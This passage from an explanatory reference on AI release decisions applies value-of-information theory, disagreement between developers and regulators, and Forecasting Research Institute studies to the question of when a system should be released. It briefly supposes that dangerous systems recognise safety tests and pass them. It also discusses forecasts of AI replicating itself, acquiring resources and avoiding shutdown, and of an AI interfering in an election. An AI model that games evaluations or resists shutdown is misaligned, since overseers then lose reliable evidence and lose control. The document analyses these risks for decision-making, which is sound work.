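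The theorem assumes that as research hours increase from zero, the probability of each finding changes smoothly and the firm's best decision moves only gradually from the one it would make with no research. A small amount of research then changes the decision slightly, which gains almost nothing because the old decision was already the best available. It also changes how often each finding turns up, but this has no effect on value at zero hours, where the firm makes the same decision after every finding. The slope of V at zero hours is therefore zero. If research is ever worth anything, the slope must rise later, so returns increase over some range.

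Weak information is less useful in the release decision, because the decision-maker has only two options and can't shift gradually between them. At a prior of 2.6%, a test has no value unless its error rates are below about 27.5%, and a base-rate study has none unless it is right more than 83% of the time.

A small testing effort is useful to someone close to the threshold. Chade and Schlee point out that the theorem can fail when the decision maker is indifferent between options, because a slight change of belief can then change the decision. A test with error rates of 45% is worth 0.099 at a prior of exactly 1%, but nothing at 2.6%.

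The theorem can also fail if a rare result is conclusive. A procedure that certified 1% of safe systems and never certified a dangerous one would be worth about 0.010 to the chooser at 2.6%, and twice that if it certified 2%. In evaluations of AI systems, however, finding a dangerous capability is usually much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If red-teaming catches 10% of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, it is worth 0.020 to someone in the low camp, who would otherwise release. The chooser at 2.6% would otherwise withhold, so red-teaming is worth nothing to her until it catches more than 62% of dangerous systems. A small red-teaming effort is therefore easier to justify for a developer who intends to release a system than for a regulator who intends to block it.

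The theorem's generality is disputed, partly because information has no natural unit. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone, based on how fast it departs from no information. When that rate is zero, the first small amount is worthless at the margin to every decision maker. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount of information by how far the results are expected to move beliefs, and assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful experiment of each size. The first small amount then always has positive value, and with two options, returns diminish from the start. If the decision maker instead gets the least useful experiment of each size, the first small amount is worth nothing at almost every prior.

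Whitmeyer's favourable case describes AI evaluation poorly. For the chooser at 2.6%, the most useful small experiment would occasionally give strong evidence of safety, and evaluators can't produce such an experiment at will. Measuring effort by the number of independent observations doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee construct a case in which each extra observation is worth more than the one before, though they also cite a proof that the value of extra observations eventually falls.

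### Spreading effort thinly

Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people won't buy small amounts of information and will tend to specialise in producing it. The same can happen within a single release decision. Suppose the chooser could put all her effort into the test, cutting its error rates from 50% to 20%, or all of it into base-rate research, raising its accuracy from 50% to 95%. Suppose also that each improves in proportion to the effort she puts into it.

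| Share of effort on the test | Test error rates | Base-rate research is right | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 95% | 0.280 |
| 25% | 42.5% | 83.8% | 0.079 |
| 50% | 35% | 72.5% | 0.057 |
| 75% | 27.5% | 61.3% | 0.075 |
| 100% | 20% | 50% | 0.264 |

An even split gives the lowest value in the table, about a fifth of the value of either purchase alone. With any of the three splits, she releases the system only if the research favours the low camp and the system passes the test, and even then the evidence is weak.

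The result depends on quality rising in proportion to effort. It changes if half of her effort is enough for a test with 30% error rates or for research that is right 80% of the time, and doubling the effort improves them only to 25% and 85%. Putting everything into the test is then worth 0.087, and putting everything into the research is worth 0.040. Splitting the effort is worth 0.174, although the half-effort test and the half-effort research are each worth nothing alone.

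## When the people deciding hold different priors

The chooser in the running example gave the two camps equal weight, but when the camps have to decide together, there may be nobody to do that. Suppose a developer holds the low camp's prior of 0.2%, a regulator holds the high camp's prior of 5%, and neither will compromise. Each can still value a test under their own prior, and a test with 10% error rates is worth 0.078 to the developer and 0.360 to the regulator. At a price of 0.2, the regulator would buy the test and the developer wouldn't, and each choice would be correct under that party's prior.

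Those two values assume that each party would get its own way without the test, but the developer would release the system and the regulator would withhold it, and only one of those can happen. The table instead values the test against the decision that would be made without it, and assumes that both parties follow the result.

| Without the test, the system is | Value to the low camp | Value to the high camp |
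|---|---|---|
| released | 0.078 | 4.360 |
| withheld | 0.878 | 0.360 |

The party being overruled has the most to gain from a test. If the regulator can block the release, the test is worth 0.878 to the developer, because she expects the system to pass and the block to end. That is about 11 times what it would be worth to her if she could release the system anyway. She should be willing to pay for it herself even at a price of 0.5, which is more than the 0.360 it is worth to the regulator. The two values in the bottom row average 0.619, the test's value to the chooser who weights the camps equally. But when the regulator has a veto, both parties gain from a test that costs less than 0.360, even if they don't agree on weights.

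### Choosing alike without agreeing

Both camps would follow the 10% test, so they would make the same choice whether the system passes or is flagged. They would still disagree as much as before about the probability that it is dangerous. After a pass, the low camp would put it at 0.02% and the high camp at 0.58%. After a flag, they would put it at 1.8% and 32%.

Before the test, the low camp's odds of danger are 1 to 499 and the high camp's are 1 to 19, so they differ by a factor of about 26. Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, which cancels:

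(high camp's odds × likelihood ratio) / (low camp's odds × likelihood ratio) = high camp's odds / low camp's odds

A result that both camps interpret in the same way therefore leaves the ratio of their odds unchanged. The gap in percentage points does change, from 4.8 points before the test to 0.6 after a pass or 30 after a flag. The flag persuades the low camp to withhold the system, even though it widens this gap.

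The camps choose alike after either result only if a flag lifts the low camp's odds above the danger threshold of 1 to 99 and a pass brings the high camp's odds below it. A flag needs a likelihood ratio above 499/99, or 5.04, and a pass needs one below 19/99, or 1/5.21. The 10% test meets both requirements, with ratios of 9 and 1/9. It would still meet them with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17.9% if the miss rate stayed at 10%, or a miss rate of up to about 17.3% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%.

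A test that meets only one of these conditions ends the dispute some of the time. If it misses 5% of dangerous systems and flags 40% of safe ones, both camps want to release after a pass. After a flag, the low camp puts the chance of danger at 0.5% and still wants to release, while the high camp puts it at 11% and still wants to withhold.

The stakes set the threshold, but some tests can't guarantee that the camps will agree, whatever the stakes. For both a flag and a pass to produce agreement, the flag's likelihood ratio divided by the pass's must exceed 26, the factor between the camps' prior odds. This figure is 81 for the 10% test but 16 for a test with 20% error rates, so at least one result of the 20% test will leave the camps divided. Two independent runs of the 20% test would produce agreement if the results matched, but 32% of the time the system would pass one run and fail the other,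 which would leave both camps with their original odds.

Even the 10% test leads both camps to act on its result only over a range of stakes. The low camp will withhold after a flag only if it thinks a dangerous release is more than 55 times as bad as withholding a safe system, and the high camp will release after a pass only if it thinks it is less than 171 times as bad. A regulator in the high camp who puts the figure at 300 would withhold even after a pass.

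### Why disagreement gives people a reason to look for evidence

Economists have studied whether people who disagree put more effort into finding evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision maker who both want a decision a that matches an unknown quantity ω. Each loses (a − ω)². They differ only in what they expect ω to be, which is 0 for the decision maker and μ for the adviser. Both priors have variance σ₀².

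The adviser can put effort into finding a signal, which is the true ω plus some random error with variance σ₁². After seeing it, each of them gives the signal a weight of ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²) and their own prior expectation a weight of 1 − ρ. Their disagreement shrinks from μ to (1 − ρ)μ. If both see the signal, the adviser's expected gain from finding it is

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

where σ̃² is the variance that remains after the signal. The part in the first brackets is the gain from knowing more, which is the same for every adviser. The rest is the gain from persuading the decision maker, and it grows with the disagreement. If both variances are 1, for example, the signal is worth 0.5 to an adviser who already agrees with the decision maker, 1.25 to one whose μ is 1, and 3.5 to one whose μ is 2.

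The adviser thinks the truth lies near his own prior, so he expects honest evidence to pull the decision maker toward him. She expects it to pull him toward her. The same is true of the two camps. Before a 10% test, the low camp expects the result to lower the high camp's probability from 5% to 3.8% on average, while the high camp expects it to raise the low camp's from 0.20% to 0.27%. Both camps therefore have a reason to want the test, although they can't both be right.

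In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who shares the decision maker's prior but has different aims has no motive to gather evidence to persuade her, because he doesn't expect it to move her toward his preferred choice. This is less clear-cut when there are only two options. A developer who accepts the prior of 2.6% but thinks a dangerous release is only 20 times as bad as a delay would release the system. If a regulator who thinks it is 99 times as bad is withholding the system, a 10% test is worth 0.825 to the developer, because a pass would change the regulator's choice.

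Disagreement also gives the adviser a reason to hide results. Che and Kartik assume that he can't falsify a signal but can claim to have found none, and he does so when the signal would move the decision away from the one he favors. The decision maker knows this, so she treats silence as evidence against his view, an effect Che and Kartik call prejudice. To avoid it, the adviser works even harder to find something he can show her.

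Suppose a regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.5% and would release the system without more information. A developer who puts it at 0.2% can privately run a test with 20% error rates. If the test flags danger, his probability rises to 0.8% and he still wants to release. Seeing the flag would raise hers to 2.0%, so he doesn't report it. But if she thinks there is an 80% chance that he ran the test, his silence alone raises her probability to about 1.2%, and she won't release the system unless he shows her a genuine pass.

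Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker does better with an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little than with one who shares her view. A small disagreement makes the adviser work noticeably harder and hide very little. They also find that handing him the decision makes him work less, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. This is a point in favour of giving a regulator a veto over release, provided she can make developers publish the results of every test they run.

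### When they also dispute the test

The persuasion argument assumes that both sides read the evidence the same way. Suppose the developer trusts the 10% test, but the regulator thinks that dangerous systems often recognise the test and that half of them pass it. She gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 0.56, while the developer gives it 1/9. After a pass, the regulator puts the probability of danger at 2.8% and still withholds. The developer puts it at 0.02%, and the ratio between their odds has grown from 26 to 131.

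A test that would have been worth 0.878 to the developer is now worth nothing, because no result would change the regulator's choice. The developer would do better to pay for evidence about how often the test misses dangerous models. If the regulator thinks miss rates of 10% and 50% are equally likely, she won't accept a pass at first, because it would leave her probability that the model is dangerous at 1.7%. Running the test on three models known to be dangerous could be enough to change that. If it caught all three, she would put the miss rate at about 16%, and a pass would then lower her probability to 0.92%, just under the threshold. If she is certain that the miss rate is 50%, no number of catches will change her mind.

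### Priors held as ranges

Someone who can't choose between the camps may prefer not to hold a single prior. Philosophers and statisticians represent her beliefs as a range of probabilities and update each one separately when evidence arrives. If her range runs from 0.2% to 5%, either result of the 10% test moves the whole range to one side of the threshold, so she knows what to do.

Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose a chooser knows that developers train half of comparable systems by method A and half by method B, and that 0.8% of all these systems are dangerous. All the dangerous ones come from one method, but she has no idea which. Without knowing how the new system was trained, she puts the probability of danger at 0.8% and releases it, at an expected loss of 0.792.

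Someone now offers to tell her the method for free. Whether it is A or B, the probability of danger is either 1.6% or zero, depending on which method is the dangerous one, so her 0.8% becomes a range from 0% to 1.6%. Suppose she always picks the option with the lower worst-case expected loss. That loss is 1.584 for releasing and 1 for withholding, so she withholds. Her expected loss over systems of both kinds is then 0.992, and she would accept an extra loss of up to 0.200 to avoid being told the method.

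Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because she acts as if A were the dangerous method after hearing "A" and as if B were after hearing "B". Nobody with a single set of probabilities would do both. Learning how a system was trained would be useful if she could also learn which method is dangerous. She would then withhold only systems trained by that method, and her expected loss would fall to 0.492.

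Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed this widening, called dilation, in 1993. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) gave cases in which a person would pay to avoid free evidence. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that people whose uncertainty is a set of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information that is relevant to what they are predicting.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) by comparing a person who holds a range of probabilities to a committee. In their example, two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them in unknown proportions. Mrs Black thinks all the black marbles are in one urn, and Mr White thinks they are all in the other. If either could bet alone on a marble's colour, they would first want to know which urn it will come from. But the committee places the bet, and the two members would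 draw opposite conclusions from learning the urn, so neither can count on the committee to bet well afterwards.

Bradley and Steele blame the worst-case rule for refusals of free evidence. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the range. By Good's theorem, each committee member thinks that learning, then choosing what that member would choose, is at least as good as not learning. The rule never excludes those later choices, so refusing free evidence is never certain to be better than learning. The rule therefore sometimes allows refusal but never requires it. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities does better.

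In the example with the two training methods, someone who suspects method A would expect a loss between 0.492 and 1.292 after learning the method, depending on what the committee then did, compared with 0.792 without learning it. The rule allows either choice, which is little help to a committee deciding whether to commission a study. The committee can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance what it will do after each finding. If it can bind itself, it can always commit to ignoring the evidence, so the evidence can't make it worse off.

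### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is another rule for choosing without weights. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice available to someone who knew the true base rate, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The table applies the rule to the two camps, using a test with 20% error rates.

| Policy | Regret if the base rate is 0.2% | Regret if it is 5% | Largest regret |
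|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| Withhold | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Release with a probability of 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Follow the test | 0.041 | 0.230 | 0.230 |

Neither camp would follow this test if it could decide alone. But by their own estimates, the low camp loses only 0.041 by following it and the high camp loses 0.230, and each would lose much more if the other got its way. The test is therefore a reasonable compromise between camps that won't share a prior. The 10% test requires no compromise, since both camps would follow it.

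The weakness of minimax regret is that the most extreme figure on the list can control the choice. If a third camp put the base rate at 7.8% or more, the largest regret from following the 20% test would be above 0.800, and the rule would favour withholding over the test. The rule doesn't account for that camp's credibility, so whoever draws up the list of camps can strongly influence the result.

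Minimax regret can also guide what data to collect, as in Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski's "More Data or Better Data?" (2017). In one of their cases, a researcher divides a budget between a cheap survey that some people don't answer and an expensive one that measures everyone accurately. Dominitz and Manski make no assumptions about the people who don't answer, so the cheap survey leaves some uncertainty however large it is.

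The dispute over the base rate could have the same cause. Suppose developers publish findings on 95% of comparable systems, and 0.2% of those are dangerous. The unpublished systems could all be safe or all be dangerous, so the true base rate is between 0.19% and 5.19%. More findings of the usual kind would not narrow that range. The low camp might assume that the missing systems are like the others, and the high camp that about 96% of them are dangerous. One accurate audit of a randomly chosen missing system would be very informative. If the audit found the system safe, the result would favour the low camp by a Bayes factor of about 26. The chooser who weights the camps equally needs a factor of only 5 to release.

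### Stating belief, plausibility and ignorance separately

Two people may also give different probabilities without disagreeing much about the evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. He suggests using three shares that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The belief that a catastrophe will happen is C, and its plausibility is C + I.

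He illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The probability is C/(C + N), or 1/3, which is the share of stars among the sides seen.

Lohn applies this to two groups in a Forecasting Research Institute study, sceptics who put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group who put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.05%. The sceptics would then be 49.95% certain that extinction won't happen and 50% ignorant, while the concerned group would be 0.15% certain that it won't and 99.8% ignorant. They would disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is. Lohn says nobody can tell whether the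 groups meant this, because nobody asked them. He wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is.

The answers could change which research is worth funding. In the running example, both camps could have a 0.02% belief in danger, while the low camp is 9.98% certain of safety and the high camp is 0.38% certain. A study of past AI incidents would then be a poor way to settle their dispute, because they already agree on the evidence of danger. Evidence that systems are safe would address their disagreement.

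The three shares don't settle whether to release the system. For both camps, belief is 0.02%, below the 1% threshold, and plausibility is 90% or more, above it. A regulator who went by belief would release the system, and one who went by plausibility would block almost anything new. Lohn expects that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that lead to more aggressive policy. If the chooser uses his formula to convert the shares back into probabilities, she gets the original 0.2% and 5%, so every value in the running example stays the same.

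The value of a test also depends on how several people's shares are combined. Lohn describes Dempster's rule, which treats experts as independent sources of evidence, and logarithmic pooling, which suits experts who have judged the same evidence differently. If neither camp admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a probability of danger of about 0.01%, lower than either camp's figure, because it counts each camp's confidence in safety as separate evidence. Logarithmic pooling gives 1.02%, and a simple average gives 2.6%. The 10% test is worth nothing at 0.01%, 0.790 at 1.02% and 0.619 at 2.6%.

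Lohn concedes that having several methods that can give such different results is an important shortcoming. Whether the two camps should use Dempster's rule or pooling depends on how much of their evidence is the same. If both have read the same few incident reports and evaluations, as seems likely with AI systems, Dempster's rule would count that evidence twice.

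## What forecasting projects have done to beliefs about AI risk

The sceptics and the concerned group in Lohn's example are real people who took part in a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which the leading forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock co-founded. The institute has tried several times to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk and what would bring their views closer. In the running example, a project that settled the dispute between the two groups would be worth 0.400 to the chooser. The institute's record gives some idea of how much of that value a real project could provide.

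In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity and had incentives to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record on resolved questions, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion.

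### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe this second attempt, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

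The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end.

Even that small change may have had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of policymakers and the public, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and AI risk was suddenly in the news. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. A comparison group that followed the news but skipped the debate would have helped separate the effect of the news from that of the debate.

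By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues found more agreement about the long run. For a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being, the median sceptic gave a probability of 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

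### What would change their minds by 2030

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their beliefs about 2100. They and the institute's staff suggested about 250 ideas. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated what each person's forecast should be if the answer was no.

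The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluation organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

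The groups attach very different meanings to that finding.

| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that evaluators report these abilities by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 1.00% | 25.00% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.10% | 22.78% |

A sceptic's odds of catastrophe would be about ten times as high after a yes as after a no, compared with only about 1.1 times for a concerned participant. (Each figure is a separate median, so a column doesn't describe any one person.) The groups therefore disagree about the test as well as the prior, as the regulator and the developer did over the test's miss rate. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would respond to a demonstration. Several more years without one would mildly reassure the concerned group.

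These figures are also uncertain. The researchers asked almost the same question twice, once as a ten-minute forecast and once as an hour-long one. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe given a yes was 0.25% in the short version and 1% in the long one.

Other questions were informative to only one group. Apart from METR's findings, concerned participants would learn most from a theoretical solution to aligning AI with human aims, or from a declared war between major powers. Sceptics would learn more from progress in technologies that could kill everyone, or from an AI system that interfered in an election on its own initiative. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether the median superforecaster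 would put extinction at 5% or more by 2030, and for the concerned group, whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates.

That is a poor guide to what anyone should study. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among their peers as a sign of surprising new information. If so, a funder would still have to work out what that information might be.

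Learning the answers to six questions would not have changed the median person's view of AI risk in either group. The questions included whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment and whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year.

### How the institute measures a good question

To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used what they call the value of information. It is a different quantity from the one in the rest of this reference, so the name here is *entropy-based value of information*. Entropy measures how unsure a probability leaves someone about a yes-or-no question:

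H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If someone's probability is p now, and a question has a probability q of a yes, after which they would move to p₁, and would otherwise move to p₀, the question's entropy-based value is the expected fall in entropy:

H(p) − q · H(p₁) − (1 − q) · H(p₀)

One of their examples is Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28% if this happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. The entropy of her forecast is 0.217 (using base-10 logarithms), and learning the answer would reduce it by 0.0045 on average. That is 2.08% of the maximum reduction, which would come from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

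The institute reports this percentage because the raw figures tend to be higher for people who are unsure. Someone who puts the risk at 25% has about 70 times as much entropy to lose as someone who puts it at 0.1%. Even by percentage, no question came close to removing all uncertainty. When each participant picked the question most informative to them, the median was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the sceptics.

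Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrative questions to show what percentages of that size mean. Each has a 20% chance of a yes answer. A concerned person at 25% would move to 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no. A sceptical person at 1% would move to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no.

Suppose these were probabilities that a system is dangerous, and each person had to decide whether to release it, using a 1% threshold. The concerned person would withhold it at their initial 25% and after either answer, at 6.2% or 29.7%, so the question is worth 0 to their decision. The sceptical person starts exactly at the threshold, where releasing and withholding both have an expected loss of 0.990. After a yes, they would withhold, with an expected loss of 0.966. After a no, they would release, with an expected loss of 0.406. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average loss is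 0.518, so the question is worth about 0.47 to them. Measured by entropy, however, the concerned person's question is more than five times as informative as the sceptical person's.

The same calculation for some of the disputes over the base rate shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| What the chooser learns | Probability now | Share of maximum entropy removed | Value to the release decision |
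|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the base rate is 2% or 50% | 26% | 31% | 0 |
| Whether the base rate is 0.2% or 5% | 2.6% | 12% | 0.400 |
| Answer to the sceptical person's question | 1% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Answer to the concerned person's question | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| Whether the base rate is 0.8% or 1.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.100 |

If a funder ranked the projects on this list by entropy, a worthless one would come first and a useful one last, which is Howard's objection to Shannon's measure.

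Entropy does have a connection to decisions, though. Suppose the losses are scaled so that C and L add up to 1. The danger threshold t is then equal to C, and the expected loss of the better choice is the smaller of t(1 − p) and (1 − t)p. Adding this up over every possible threshold, with equal weight on equal steps in the log odds of t, gives

∫ min(t(1 − p), (1 − t)p) / (t(1 − t)) dt = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

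where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The right side is the entropy of p in natural logarithms. The entropy-based value of a question is therefore its decision value summed over all possible stakes.

That makes it a reasonable default for a funder who doesn't know which decisions the answer will inform, but a poor one for someone who knows her stakes, because most of the sum comes from thresholds that aren't hers. The concerned person's question is useful only if the threshold is between 6.2% and 29.7%, which means a dangerous release is between about 2.4 and 15 times as bad as withholding a safe system. At nine times as bad, the question is worth 0.076 to the concerned person, and the sceptical person's question is worth nothing.

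The institute also measures how much closer in their beliefs two people can expect to be once they know the answer to a question, which it calls the value of discrimination. This measure has the same limitation. If the medians on the METR question were probabilities of danger, a concerned participant would withhold whatever METR found. A sceptic would release after a no and be exactly at the threshold after a yes. The best question for closing the gap would therefore have no value for either person's decision.

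### Finding better questions

The institute has also studied how to find good forecasting questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The researchers asked each person for events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though that chance could depend on an earlier event in the same chain. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight forecasters with strong records rated how much each would change their own estimates.

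They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

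Answering the most informative question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, would remove 6.34% of the maximum entropy. Answering the best platform question, whether researchers would succeed in aligning AI systems far more capable than humans, would remove 0.28%. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, the platforms were not trying to find informative questions, so they are a weak baseline for the ninefold gain.

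The method is also expensive, requiring more than 20 interviews, 75 precise questions and a long round of conditional forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend drawing only one or two questions from each interview in future, and possibly having language models or paid crowds do part of the work. They would keep the full version for well-funded topics of particularly high value.

The ratings have two limitations that matter for a release decision. The eight raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and more worried experts tended to value different questions, particularly on alignment. The ratings are also the raters' predictions about their own future beliefs. Until the questions begin to resolve in 2030, nobody can check whether the raters will update as much as they expect.

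A question that could change a release decision is unlikely to do so for someone who starts at a low probability. A person at 0.1% should expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because their possible later probabilities must average 0.1%. This may be why the sceptical raters favoured questions about dramatic harms, which are unlikely but would raise the raters' estimates a lot.

### From catastrophe to a base rate

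All of these forecasts are about catastrophe by 2100, whereas a base rate is the share of AI systems that are too dangerous to release. Almost any view on one is compatible with almost any view on the other.

A simple model shows what it takes to connect them. Suppose developers release n comparable systems before 2100, a share b of them are dangerous, and each dangerous release leads to a catastrophe with probability h, independently of the others. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then

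P = 1 − (1 − bh)ⁿ

With 1,000 releases, bh must be about 0.00029 for a 25% chance of catastrophe and about 0.000001 for a 0.1% chance. The table gives the base rates that fit each forecast.

| Chance that a dangerous release ends in catastrophe | Base rate that fits a 25% forecast | Base rate that fits a 0.1% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.29% | 0.001% |

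A 25% forecast of catastrophe is compatible with a base rate close to the low camp's 0.2% or far above the high camp's 5%. The two groups might even share a base rate. If both put it at 5%, the concerned group would have to think that about one dangerous release in 170 ends in catastrophe, and the sceptics about one in 50,000. In that case, a study of the base rate wouldn't bring their catastrophe forecasts any closer. If they also agreed on how bad a dangerous release is, they would agree on which systems to withhold.

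Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement. The only one close to a base rate is how often AI systems will acquire goals that could end in everyone's death. Another is how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, which affects how many such systems there will be before 2100. The other two, which both affect h, are whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger.

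The model also leaves out several things that affect the link between the base rate and the probability of catastrophe. Dangerous releases are unlikely to be independent, since developers copy each other's methods and a flaw in one system may recur in others. A catastrophe could start with a system that a developer used only internally. Forecasters also account for expected precautions, so someone who is confident that regulators will block dangerous systems may give a low probability of catastrophe even if they think the base rate is high.

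Most harms that would make a release a mistake are much smaller than extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's forecast was 1%, roughly ten times the median for existential catastrophe. A serious cyberattack would be more likely than either, and may be a regulator's main worry. To put a value on settling the base rate, a forecasting project would have to ask about systems directly, for example how many of the next 100 models with a certain capability would fail a thorough audit.

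### What newer forecasts have added

By 2025 many of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts against the outcomes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on AI progress that occurred, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more than experts.

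If a single outcome had these two probabilities, it would favour the experts by a Bayes factor of about 2.5. If the chooser treated it as equally good evidence that the high camp is right about the danger, her weight on that camp would rise from 50% to 72%, and the value of settling the dispute would fall from 0.400 to about 0.23. But predicting test scores is a different skill from predicting harm, and someone may have underestimated AI progress and still be right that few systems are dangerous.

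Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, draws a similar distinction in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026). He writes that most forecasters have substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities, but that the evidence on forecasts of adoption, social impact and risk is less clear. He finds the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters underwhelming and would like the research to identify which experts to trust.

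The institute hopes to do that with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys forecasters repeatedly. Rosenberg also expects the panel to provide more evidence on adoption, social effects and risk, especially as some forecasters predict transformative change within a few years. That evidence may settle more about the pace of AI than about its danger. The 2023 participants largely agreed that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they still disagreed about the risk.

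The institute's 2025 study of biological risks from language models is more relevant to a release decision, because it collected forecasts that depended on a test result. A decision-maker can use such forecasts to work out what a result is worth. Suppose a panel puts the probability of danger at 2.6%, or 19.4% if the system is flagged. The odds rise by a factor of 9, so the panel's forecasts imply a likelihood ratio of 9 for a flag, the same as for a test with 10% error rates. If the panel gives only 4% after a flag, the ratio is about 1.6 and it would learn little from the test. Evaluators can estimate a likelihood ratio this way when they have no known-dangerous systems to try the test on, although the estimate is still a judgement that nobody has checked against cases.

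Rosenberg reports that superforecasters and domain experts have so far agreed relatively closely about biological and cyber risks. Their agreement is useful to a developer deciding on safeguards, but it does little to settle the larger dispute.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI catastrophe at all. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers have past cases from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen many small impacts and can calculate how the frequency falls with size. Extinction from AI has no comparable cases or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters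 have only judgement to rely on.

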